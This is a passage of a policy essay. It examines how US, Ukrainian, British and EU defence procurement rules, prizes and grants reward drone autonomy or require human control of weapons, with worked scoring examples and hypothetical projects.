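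Twenty-five companies entered the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia in February and March 2026, and 11 won orders. DroneXL (2026) reports that about 100 service members flew the drones after two hours of training on each model, and that the scoring method is on the programme's website. One mission was to find and destroy targets within three miles in an urban area, where buildings can block the radio link. Evaluators scored accuracy, setup time and the time taken to find the target, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The operators also judged whether they would take the drone into battle. Companies could earn bonus points in an optional live-ammunition test.

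Nearly all of this scoring measures results. A drone could earn the same points for finding its target sooner whether it steered itself through the streets or was simply easy to fly. UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* reports that officials warned the ranking showed how drones did in particular scenarios and did not identify the best drone overall. The warning applies to any result score, since a company can only score well on what the testers thought to include.

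The second Gauntlet is harder to classify. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* describes planned trials with continuous jamming, day and night missions, moving targets and four days of operator training. The trials would also "more heavily reward autonomy features", such as target-recognition software, guidance for the last stretch of the flight and anything that reduces the operator's mental load.

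That description fits two different rules. The judges might score only results, in which case drones with self-guidance software would earn more points because the jamming makes it harder to hit anything without it. Or the judges might give points for the software itself. The difference would matter for a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so an operator can steer it all the way to the target. This drone could score as well on results as one that guides itself, but it would lose points for needing an operator if the judges scored autonomy.

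The programme has at least considered giving points for features. According to the same article, a related prize for warheads may lead to better scores for drones that carry a warhead from one of a few preferred manufacturers. This may be sensible if the Pentagon already trusts those warheads, but it would reward a component rather than what the drone achieves with it.

Small differences in score can be worth a lot of money. For the long-range mission, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* gives planned orders of 8,500 drones for the winner and 4,000 for fifth place, at a target price of $5,500 each. First place would bring in about $47 million and fifth place $22 million, while the company in sixth would get no order. Those figures were estimates, but they give companies a strong reason to add any feature that might earn a few points.

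Under the programme's simpler rule for reusable drones that drop bombs, the Pentagon sets its price and quantities in advance and commits to buying prototypes from any company that meets the Gauntlet benchmarks, ExecutiveGov reports. Because the benchmarks set a threshold for results, a company that has met them gains nothing by removing the operator from one more decision, unless that makes the drone cheaper to build.

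The third phase, which opened in September 2026, covers deep strikes and close combat, including underground. *Drone Dominance*, a page by NSTXL, the consortium that handles the applications, lists documents on software safety for armed drones and on the data that companies must supply for a safety review. Such a review could be a good place to require proof that a drone waits for an order, but weapons safety reviews can be much narrower and mainly cover the risk of a warhead going off by accident.

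### Prizes and grants elsewhere

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, often asks for working products. In one call for equipment, it wanted a demonstration within three months and preferred companies that had already demonstrated performance. It asked about size, weight, power, cost, ruggedness and ease of setup. DIU was mostly scoring results, which favours products that are already finished.

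The unit's swarm prize is an earmark, because only software that lets one person direct many drones can win it. It is also an autonomy score if the judges count how many drones that person can launch at once, since companies then have a reason to remove her from decisions she has time to make. They have no such reason if the judges count completed missions.

Grants from Ukraine's Brave1 could fall into any of the three categories, depending on the call. A call only for drones that lock on to targets by themselves would be an earmark, while a call that ranked drones by hits under jamming would use a result score. It is unclear whether evidence of human command improves a company's chances. Ukraine also runs a very crude result score, separate from the grants, in which military units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video and spend them on equipment in Brave1's online market. Units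 get no extra points for using a more autonomous drone or for choosing targets more carefully.

Britain has an earmark that is easier to defend. In 2026 its defence ministry opened a competition for new ideas in autonomy and robotics, with £600,000 for the first stage and at most £60,000 for each proposal. Dstl, the defence laboratory that funds the competition, says in its announcement, *New and novel*, that the first stage is for speculative research that does not yet aim at a working system. Such research has no battlefield results to score, so the funder has to choose by subject. It could still ask applicants how a person would command any machine that came out of the research.

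### Why agencies pay for autonomy

The Pentagon's basic reason, given in Hegseth's June order, is that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them in large numbers. Goussac and Boulanin note that Hegseth had already told the department in January to become an "AI-first" force. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the Pentagon also wants to rely less on a few very expensive aircraft and ships, and cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

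That estimate is good evidence for buying drones but much weaker evidence for autonomy, because soldiers steer many of those drones by video. People easily confuse drones with autonomy when one budget and one command cover both.

There are better arguments for autonomy itself. An article in The Cipher Brief points out that machines don't tire, so they can keep up pressure on an enemy during lulls when human crews have to rest. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends autonomous ground vehicles because they would put fewer service members in danger. A drone that can finish its task after losing its radio link is useful against an enemy who jams signals. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), in which Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress for a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail, for processing data,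 and for speeding up command decisions.

An army can measure most of these benefits by counting the hours a machine keeps working, the soldiers who stay behind cover and the missions completed under jamming. So the agencies' reasons mostly support scoring results, and the agencies need a further reason to justify an earmark.

The best argument for rewarding autonomy as such is the need to build an industry. Hegseth calls this a stable demand signal, meaning that companies will invest in factories and new designs if they know the Pentagon will keep buying. A result score can't provide that assurance on its own, because a young company may lose the first contest and run out of money before the second. New machines would also have to compete with crewed ones that engineers have improved for decades. I find this persuasive as a case for supporting drone production for a few years. But it doesn't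 justify an autonomy score, because orders keep a factory running whether or not its drones wait for a person's approval.

The main objection to earmarks and autonomy scores is that they reward removing people even where that adds nothing. Take a drone sent to destroy an empty bridge. The radio link works, the bridge will not move, and the operator needs five seconds to approve the strike. Removing the operator saves those five seconds but does not improve the chance of a hit. An autonomy score would still give the company points for the change, and the drone would then carry the same software on a later mission over a town. An earmark can have a similar but less direct effect if the definition of an autonomous system requires the machine to act alone.

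A defender of such rules could reply that the link will sometimes fail, and that a company that practises on the bridge will be ready when the enemy starts jamming. That is a reason to test the drone under jamming and to automate its navigation, but the drone can still wait for an order before striking.

Result scores are only as good as the tests behind them. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and on assessing the risk to civilians. The June order also puts the same official in charge of both promoting unmanned systems and overseeing their operational tests. The Gauntlets show that the Pentagon can still run large trials with real soldiers. But a trial that measures hits and setup time will not show how often a drone picks the wrong target in a crowded street if it was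 not designed to measure that.

### Two bids in numbers

A hypothetical tender shows how much the choice of criteria can matter. Two companies bid to supply a drone, and the buyer scores each bid out of 100 on four criteria. Control evidence means tests, design documents or records that show the drone strikes only on a person's order.

| | Performance | Autonomy | Price | Control evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
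| Bid A | 80 | 95 | 70 | 30 |
| Bid B | 80 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Drones A and B perform equally well in the trials. B is a little cheaper, so it scores higher on price, but A needs fewer human decisions. Suppose the buyer gives performance a weight of 50 per cent, autonomy 30 and price 20, and ignores control evidence. A then scores 40 + 28.5 + 14 = 82.5, and B scores 40 + 18 + 15 = 73. A wins by 9.5 points even though it costs more and performs no better.

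A's lead came entirely from its autonomy score. If the buyer moves the 30 points for autonomy to performance, B wins by 79 to 78.

The buyer could instead move some weight from autonomy to control evidence. Each point moved lowers A's score by 0.65, because A loses 0.95 for autonomy and gains only 0.30 for control. B's score rises by 0.30. The gap of 9.5 therefore shrinks by 0.95 per point, and the bids tie at 76 after 10 points. If the buyer moves 15, B wins by 77.5 to 72.75.

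This works only because the drones perform equally well. If A scored 90 for performance, it would start 14.5 ahead, and the buyer would have to move more than 15 points before B won. The buyer has to publish the weights before it sees the bids, so it cannot know how many points will be enough. The European Defence Fund also ranks proposals with weighted award criteria. Any funder that does so has this problem if it relies on the weights alone to protect human command.

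A pass mark avoids this problem. If every bid must score at least 60 for control evidence, the buyer excludes A, which scores 30. A company that knows about the pass mark in advance will probably build its drone differently, and might then offer both good performance and good control evidence.

However, if the pass mark excludes A, B is the only bidder left and can hold out for more money. The buyer also has to explain what earns a 60. If the evaluators accept a well-written description of the approval button, A's company can reach the mark by improving the description without changing the system.

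## Human control as a condition of European grants and civilian purchases

The European Defence Fund protects human control with a pass-or-fail rule and does not score proposals on it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the fund, which helps companies and research institutes from several countries develop military technology together. The fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027 and was supporting 162 projects by March 2025, according to the Commission's *The European Defence Fund* (2025). The projects produce designs and prototypes that national armed forces may later buy.

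Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up the European Defence Fund, limits what the fund may support. Its first paragraph excludes products and technologies that international law already prohibits. Under its second paragraph, the fund may not pay to develop a lethal autonomous weapon that carries out "strikes against humans" unless the design leaves "the possibility for meaningful human control" of the weapon's "selection and engagement decisions". The fund may still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

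*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, calls this rule the first binding international law to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. It restricts only the fund's money, so an EU country can still develop such a weapon from its own budget.

Under the rule, a weapon that attacks only objects can probably qualify without meaningful human control, but short descriptions can make the rule sound broader. *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, states that projects involving autonomous weapons must ensure meaningful human control, although its next sentence gives the narrower rule.

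### What the words exclude

The regulation defines 24 terms but does not define "lethal autonomous weapon" or "meaningful human control". It defines "control" as decisive influence over a company, because it also restricts foreign ownership of the firms that receive funding.

The word "lethal" limits the exclusion to weapons that kill. A robot that fires stun rounds would probably not be excluded, even though stun rounds can kill.

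"Possibility" means a weapon passes if a person could control it, whether or not anyone does. This standard suits a grant fairly well, because the fund pays for a design and can't dictate how an army will use the product years later. But a weapon passes even if soldiers will probably switch off its control features.

"Selection and engagement decisions" covers both choosing a target and attacking it. If software picks the target and a person can only approve or refuse the shot, it is unclear whether that is enough control. A cautious official would want human control over both decisions, since that person has little to go on besides the software's identification of the target.

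In *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, a paper for the French institute IRIS, Santopinto (2024) objects to the word "control". He argues that because lawmakers required human control rather than a human decision, a company can use EU money to develop software that can choose to kill, as long as it also provides for a supervisor, who may watch and do nothing. Requiring a human decision, he argues, would have ruled out EU funding for such software.

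His argument works well against "control" alone but less well against "meaningful human control", which in treaty debates means more than passive supervision. But the regulation doesn't define the phrase, so what it requires in practice depends largely on how Commission officials interpret it.

The limit to "strikes against humans" probably excludes the fewest weapons of all. The phrase could cover only weapons that search for people, or it could cover any weapon whose strikes will foreseeably kill people, including one that attacks tanks, since such attacks usually kill the crew. The narrow reading would not cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia if, as Ukrainian experts believe, its software was looking for objects such as propane tanks.

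The exception for defensive countermeasures matters more for weapons such as an automatic gun that guards a base and can fire at attackers as well as drones than for missile interceptors, which strike missiles and not people. The fund could pay for the gun if the Commission accepted that its purpose was defensive, but an army can use the same gun in an offensive. Santopinto cites the S-300, an air defence system that Russia has reportedly used to strike ground targets in Ukraine. He adds that air defences can shoot down aircraft with people in them.

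### How Parliament's rule became narrower

The Commission's original proposal dealt with autonomy only in a recital, a passage in the preamble that explains a law but creates no duty by itself. According to Turek, the recital made the eligibility of weapons designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" depend on developments in international law.

The European Parliament moved the issue into the binding articles. In 2018 it had called for an international ban on weapons that strike without meaningful human control. Its first amendment to the regulation would have excluded lethal autonomous weapons that lacked such control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", a phrase that covers tanks as well as soldiers.

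Unlike this amendment, the final text requires only the possibility of human control over a weapon, applies the exclusion only to strikes against humans, and makes an exception for defence. All three changes help companies that want to develop autonomous weapons.

Parliament did keep the word "meaningful". Santopinto reports that the member states' governments, which negotiate laws with Parliament through the Council, preferred "sufficient human control". He cites a 2020 statement in which Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, called for "sufficient human supervision". He infers from the word "sufficient" that governments wanted a looser rule. They may well have, but one statement at UN talks is fairly thin evidence of what they demanded in negotiations over the fund.

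All 27 governments voted for the regulation. Turek considers this important because some of them had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in the UN talks, and she suggests that other countries could now cite their vote. The vote is useful in debate, but it was on a fund worth billions of euros, and some governments may have accepted the phrase to get the money.

### Three hypothetical projects

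Suppose a consortium applies for money to develop a lethal autonomous munition that searches for armoured vehicles and attacks them. It has no radio link, so nobody can control it after launch. On the narrow reading, the fund can pay for it because it carries out no strikes against humans. The fund could also pay for a munition that attacks lorries, which civilians drive too. On the broad reading, the Commission would have to reject the application because armoured vehicles have crews. The history of the text favours the narrow reading, since the negotiators replaced Parliament's "individual targets" with "humans".

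Another consortium proposes a drone with two modes. In supervised mode it waits for an operator's approval, and in autonomous mode it selects and attacks people itself. The consortium could argue that human control is possible because a soldier can always choose supervised mode before take-off. An official could reply that control has to be possible during the strike, and that it isn't if the drone is in autonomous mode and has no radio link.

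The official has the better argument, because the article refers to control "when carrying out strikes". On the company's reading, any weapon would qualify if its maker added a supervised mode, even if nobody used it. The Commission could offer to fund the drone without the autonomous mode, or with an autonomous mode that attacks only objects. All this assumes that the company declares the switch, since a written application will not reveal a hidden one.

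The last project is a navigation module that lets a drone find its way by camera when jamming blocks satellite signals. The first paragraph of Article 10(6) covers "products and technologies", but the second covers only weapons. The module is not a weapon, so the fund can probably pay for it even if a company later installs it in a drone that hunts people.

A stricter rule on components would also restrict useful applications, because the same module could guide an ambulance robot or keep a drone on course while its operator decides whether to strike. EU money has already supported technology with this range of uses. The Commission reports that Ukraine uses the iMUGS ground robot to clear minefields, evacuate casualties and carry supplies, and that its forces also use surveillance and threat-recognition software from a project called AI4DEF. Software that recognises threats can inform a soldier's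 decision or help a weapon select its own target. As of April 2024, Santopinto had found no information suggesting that the EU budget had paid for autonomous lethal technology.

### How the Commission checks a proposal

Article 7 of the European Union's regulation requires each consortium to submit an ethics self-assessment, and the guidelines include detailed questions on AI. According to Turek, applicants must indicate which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must also describe "how humans will maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects".

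The Commission then screens proposals with independent experts and assesses those with serious ethical issues more thoroughly. It must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. If it accepts a sensitive project, the funding agreement must specify the conditions for the sensitive work. Setting these conditions is probably the Commission's most useful power, because they bind the consortium in a way that a general promise about human control may not.

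The weakness is that the Commission does all this before it signs the agreement, when there is often no prototype to test, so it has to rely on what the applicants write. In *The European Defence Fund*, a report for the Barcelona peace research institute Centre Delàs, Brunet (2024) calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". This is a little unfair, because the questions on AI require explanations, but Brunet is right that outside evaluators cannot easily reach a different view of a project if they have only the applicant's account. A consortium can also describe a sound approval procedure in good faith and then change the design two years later.

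The European Commission screens a proposal only if it is on the funding or reserve list and the applicants or Commission officials have already identified an ethical issue, according to its *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). By 31 July 2024 it had screened 142 proposals and given 6 of them the full assessment. This low share doesn't by itself show that officials were careless, because many of the fund's projects concern things like radar, ships and medical equipment.

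Outsiders cannot easily judge the experts because the Commission keeps their names secret. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry in 2023 after finding that the Commission relied largely on the experts' own declarations to prevent conflicts of interest. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its procedures for the fund were already stricter than those for other EU programmes. It has since agreed to examine certain interests earlier, record its decisions and improve the software that searches for conflicts.

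The standard the experts apply is not much clearer. In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) filed a request, *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the fund's first two years. The Commission identified four documents, all general guidance, and withheld three, which it released on appeal in August. Brunet, whose report drew on the network's work, found that they were mostly lists of treaties and references and set no minimum requirements for an ethical assessment.

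Companies have little guidance on how much human control a drone needs, and anyone checking the Commission's decision afterwards has little to judge it by. Turek recommends that the fund's officials explain in international talks how they apply the test. This would take very little effort and could be done without revealing any company's secrets.

It is also unclear whether the Commission has ever rejected a project under Article 10(6). The evaluation's table of monitoring data counts screenings and assessments but not rejections, and Turek's paper names no excluded project. Brunet reports that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call, but that finding concerns the EU's general financial rules on who may receive money, not the rule on weapons.

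Even if no proposal has been rejected under the rule, it may have had some effect. Companies know about the rule in advance and may leave out the features it forbids, or develop them with other money. Only about a third of proposals succeed, so a doubtful one may fail on its score without the Commission ever having to decide whether the weapon allowed enough control.

### What earns points

Article 12 lists six award criteria: a proposal's excellence or potential for disruption, its contribution to innovation, its effect on the competitiveness of European industry, its contribution to that industry's autonomy, the new cross-border cooperation it creates, and the quality and efficiency of the work. "Autonomy" here refers to European industry's independence from foreign suppliers, not to autonomous machines. For development projects, Article 22 adds efficiency over a product's life and a commitment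 by member states to jointly use, own or maintain the product.

None of these criteria gives points specifically for better human control. A consortium might still earn some by developing, for example, a release mechanism that proves a drone cannot fire without an order, because the first criterion includes advantages over existing products. But a competing consortium might propose a drone that needs no operator, which would more obviously fit the regulation's definition of a disruptive technology as one that brings about "a radical change".

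The criteria do not reward autonomy as such either. The fund favours it mainly by earmarking money for the topics it chooses each year. The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025* included research on autonomous triage and evacuation of the wounded, and on the robustness of autonomous vehicles in military operations. According to Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026), drones and autonomy were among the clearest priorities when the Commission chose 57 projects worth €1.07 billion from that year's calls. CMS notes that an earlier round funded a swarm of ten drones, partly to improve their autonomy.

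A requirement for human control would fit better in the Commission's annual work programmes or in a project's technical specifications than in the award criteria. The work programmes can contain functional requirements, which every consortium that applies under a topic has to take into account. For projects that build or test a prototype, the member states that are paying for it or intend to buy it must also agree on technical specifications. Those states could specify that a drone fires only after an authenticated order from an operator.

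The specification would then lead to tests of human control, because the regulation defines qualification as showing, with "objective evidence", that a design meets its specified requirements. The fund can pay up to 80 per cent of the cost of testing and qualification, and more in some cases, but its basic share for a prototype is only 20 per cent. It therefore offers a larger share of the cost of demonstrating control than of building the weapon. However, neither the award criteria nor Article 10(6) requires member states to include human control in the specification.

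### After the grant

The EU does not own the products of development projects, and the regulation leaves export policy to the member states. An army could buy a drone that the fund had supported and pay the company to add an autonomous mode. Article 10(6) does not require repayment in that case. Article 23, by contrast, requires a consortium to repay the money if it transfers ownership of the results to certain foreign entities against the EU's security interests.

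While a project is running, a participant must tell the Commission about any change that puts its eligibility in question. But this duty appears in the article that defines which companies are eligible, so a company that changed its weapon could argue that the duty covers only changes to the company itself, such as a new foreign owner. The Commission could prevent this argument by writing a duty to report changes in autonomy into each funding agreement.

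The regulation covers funding only until the end of 2027. In 2025 the Commission proposed merging the fund into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028, and the exclusion will carry over only if the new law contains it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* quotes a recital under which eligibility should follow developments in international law. A new treaty would therefore tighten the fund's rules, but none is likely before those rules expire.

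### Robots and vehicles in civilian service

Article 10(6) does not apply to an evacuation robot because the robot is not a weapon, but it could still drop a patient or run somebody over. Civilian agencies buy machines with similar risks, and the main rules that apply in the United States and Europe require human oversight but not human command.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget sent federal agencies two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Neither covers national security systems, which include most weapons. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it moves robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone, but an agency can decide that a particular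 use doesn't meet the definition.

Suppose a federal hospital wants a robot to carry medicines through its corridors. Under M-25-21, the agency must test the robot before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who work with it. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm if something goes wrong. A nurse with a stop button and the training to use it might satisfy the oversight requirement. The agency doesn't have to name the person who ordered each journey or the person who set the robot's speed near patients.

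The agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular use, but must explain in writing why the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. This makes exceptions fairly accountable, although the agency that wants the robot also decides whether to relax the rules. Limited pilot projects can be exempt too, which is a significant gap for robots because many start as pilots.

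M-25-22 extends some of this to contracts. An agency buying high-impact AI should include terms that let it meet the minimum practices, for instance by giving it the information and access needed to test and monitor the system. It should also require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features, which would help if a software update changed how the robot behaves around people. The memorandum sets no technical standard for oversight, so the hospital's contracting officer has to specify, for example, whether the stop button must work within half a second or five seconds.

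In Europe, Article 14 of the AI Act puts the main duty on manufacturers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which rules out overseers who have no power to intervene.

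As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, including some machinery. It leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. It does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, but CMS points out that it may apply to a military system also used for civil protection or border management. An army's evacuation robot could therefore come under the Act if a fire service borrowed it.

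Article 14 is not yet in force for these systems. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products, so it applies to most robots. A European hospital that buys a robot before then can still copy the requirements of Article 14 into its contract.

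Neither the American memoranda nor the AI Act does much to regulate grants. The memoranda concern AI that agencies use or acquire, so they normally wouldn't cover a company that receives public money to develop its own delivery robot. The AI Act doesn't cover research and development, as Santopinto notes. A programme that funds a prototype therefore has to set its own conditions.

Such conditions can greatly change a design, as a prize for driverless vehicles shows. In 2005 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $2 million to the team whose vehicle finished a desert course of about 130 miles fastest, within a ten-hour limit. The rules banned safety drivers and remote steering, so every team had to build a vehicle that drove itself. The vehicles were unarmed, and several of the engineers later worked on Google's self-driving cars.

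But DARPA also required each vehicle to carry a radio-controlled emergency stop that DARPA staff could operate. The prize thus rewarded autonomy while requiring one form of human control, and five vehicles finished the course under those rules. The emergency stop suited an empty desert, where stopping was nearly always safe. On a motorway or beside a hospital bed, a sudden stop can injure someone, so a funder would have to specify what the machine should do after a person intervenes.

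## Human judgment in United States defence procurement

DARPA's emergency stop requirement applied to one race for unarmed vehicles. For weapons, the Pentagon has a standing policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and took its current form in January 2023. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive binds only the Pentagon, but the armed services may consider only weapons that meet its standards. A company that wants to sell them an autonomous weapon therefore has to design it to meet those standards.

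### What the design must allow and the tests must show

Under the basic rule in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A weapon can meet this rule even if a careless officer later uses no judgment. The directive addresses that risk separately by requiring the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise that judgment.

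Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. It also has to show that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, breaks off or prompts an operator for more input. This second requirement is close to a testable specification, because an engineer can mark out an area on a test range, place a target just outside it and see whether the munition attacks it.

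The directive is less clear about how often the munition may get this wrong. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no number, and it leaves a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A contracting officer who wants a number may have to write one into the contract.

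The operator's controls must make clear which actions she has to take and which the weapon will take by itself, and she needs a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. The German drone contracts raised the question of whether updated software goes back to the test range. The directive requires some retesting, but testers can use simulation and decide how much to repeat.

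### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

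At the first review, the officials verify that the design includes what commanders need to exercise judgment, and that plans for testing exist. At the second, they verify that developers have demonstrated that commanders can exercise this judgment with the controls, training and doctrine that soldiers will use. The second review therefore needs evidence from a real machine. Each stage also requires a legal review.

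Formal development begins after a project passes its preliminary design review. By then a company may have spent two years on a prototype with money from a research agreement or a prize. The design rule also applies to the Pentagon's early projects, but no senior official has to check that they follow it. "Fielding" means operational use, so a unit can try an unapproved prototype in an exercise but cannot take it to war.

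The directive requires the reviews for a weapon with both an autonomous and a supervised mode. It is clearer on this point than the European Defence Fund's rule, under which a company could argue that a supervised mode makes human control possible. A weapon that has passed needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions or intended targets change substantially.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, which the directive does not define. The waiver doesn't cover the rule on design or the duty to test, so the weapon would still need tests, but the three officials would not have to look at the results.

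Nobody outside the Pentagon can easily tell how strict the reviews are. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. It inferred that either no proposed weapon had qualified or the department had waived the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. The working group that supports the reviews consists entirely of government employees and serving members of the armed forces.

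### Weapons that skip the reviews

The biggest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a single target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole model of tank. An officer who sends a munition to search a valley for any enemy tank is using an autonomous weapon, which needs the reviews. If she sends it against one particular column, the weapon can be semi-autonomous even if it finds the column and steers into it by itself. The German drones would also be exempt if they work as the ministry describes.

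This exemption creates the opposite incentive to an autonomy score. A company that leaves the choice of target to an operator spares its customer two senior Pentagon reviews. The exemption also gives companies a reason to describe borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. The definition of semi-autonomous depends partly on how soldiers intend to use the weapon, since it includes "fire and forget" missiles that pick up a target after launch if soldiers' tactics make it likely that only chosen targets will be in view. The directive asks for guidance requiring officials to document why a weapon is exempt, which at least gives inspectors inside the department a record to check.

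Other exemptions cover supervised defences that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed robots, provided they select only objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets. An automatic gun that selects attacking soldiers would need the reviews, whereas the European Defence Fund might accept it as a defensive countermeasure. Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers, are also exempt.

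The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered cyber systems. The directive also excludes any system that is not a weapon, which probably includes much of the software that proposes targets to commanders. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that American forces used such software extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Where software is excluded, the directive does not require any test of how it compiles a list of targets, even if a person approves every strike.

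### The claim about a human in the loop

Pentagon officials have repeatedly described the directive as stricter than it is. One told CNN and the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also includes an assurance that this holds for "critical operational decisions".

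The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the earlier edition, and the 2023 revision didn't change it. The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, and its senior reviewers would have almost nothing to review if every weapon needed a human in the loop.

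The officials may have meant that a person has always been in the loop so far. That could be true, and it would fit the 2019 statement that no weapon had needed a review. But past practice doesn't limit what the Pentagon can buy next. The error could also affect contracts, because a contracting officer who believes the directive already guarantees a human order has little reason to require one in the specification.

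### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memos on AI and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the main memo, which sets out the department's AI strategy, defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

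It requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to remove. He also ordered a review of funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy, which comes close to rewarding autonomy for its own sake.

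Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The text doesn't support this, because it never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and a memo on AI strategy does not cancel a separate directive by not mentioning it. Lyngaas reported in May that the directive was still in effect. The Pentagon told him that the department "maintains" its position on human operators, which amounts to a denial, though it was not replying to Human Rights Watch.

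The campaigners still had reason to worry. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board could try to waive the senior reviews. But the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive them, and the memo doesn't state which rule takes precedence.

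### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The memo also ordered the department to buy AI models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to accept the change. Its terms barred using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch describes the weapons limit as covering systems that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. The terms still allowed a lot of military work, and Claude helped to flag potential targets for commanders in Iran, according to Lyngaas.

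On 27 February Hegseth directed officials to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March as coercive and unprecedented. By May the two sides were in what Lyngaas calls a messy legal battle. A ruling on the designation could settle how far the government may go against a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it would not set a standard for human control of weapons.

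Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI, a competitor, quickly signed a deal allowing its products to be used for any lawful purpose. The law holds commanders responsible for their decisions to attack, but Lyngaas found that it puts no explicit limit on where AI may be used in choosing and striking a target. A seller relying only on the lawful-purpose term could not object to a lawful autonomous weapon. It is also unclear whether a use that violates an internal directive would still count as "lawful". If it would not, the Pentagon could change what the contract allows by revising its own policy.

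### Limits set by the buyer and by the seller

Suppose a company builds an AI model into an attack drone to interpret the camera's images. The model's developer might forbid customers to use it in fully autonomous weapons. The army might require the warhead to stay unarmed until an operator sends an authenticated order. Both rules are meant to keep a person involved, but they work differently.

The developer's rule restricts how the army uses the model, but the drone may still be able to strike without an order. To enforce the rule, the developer has to know how soldiers use the drone, which is often secret. If it discovers a violation, it can sue or stop supplying the model.

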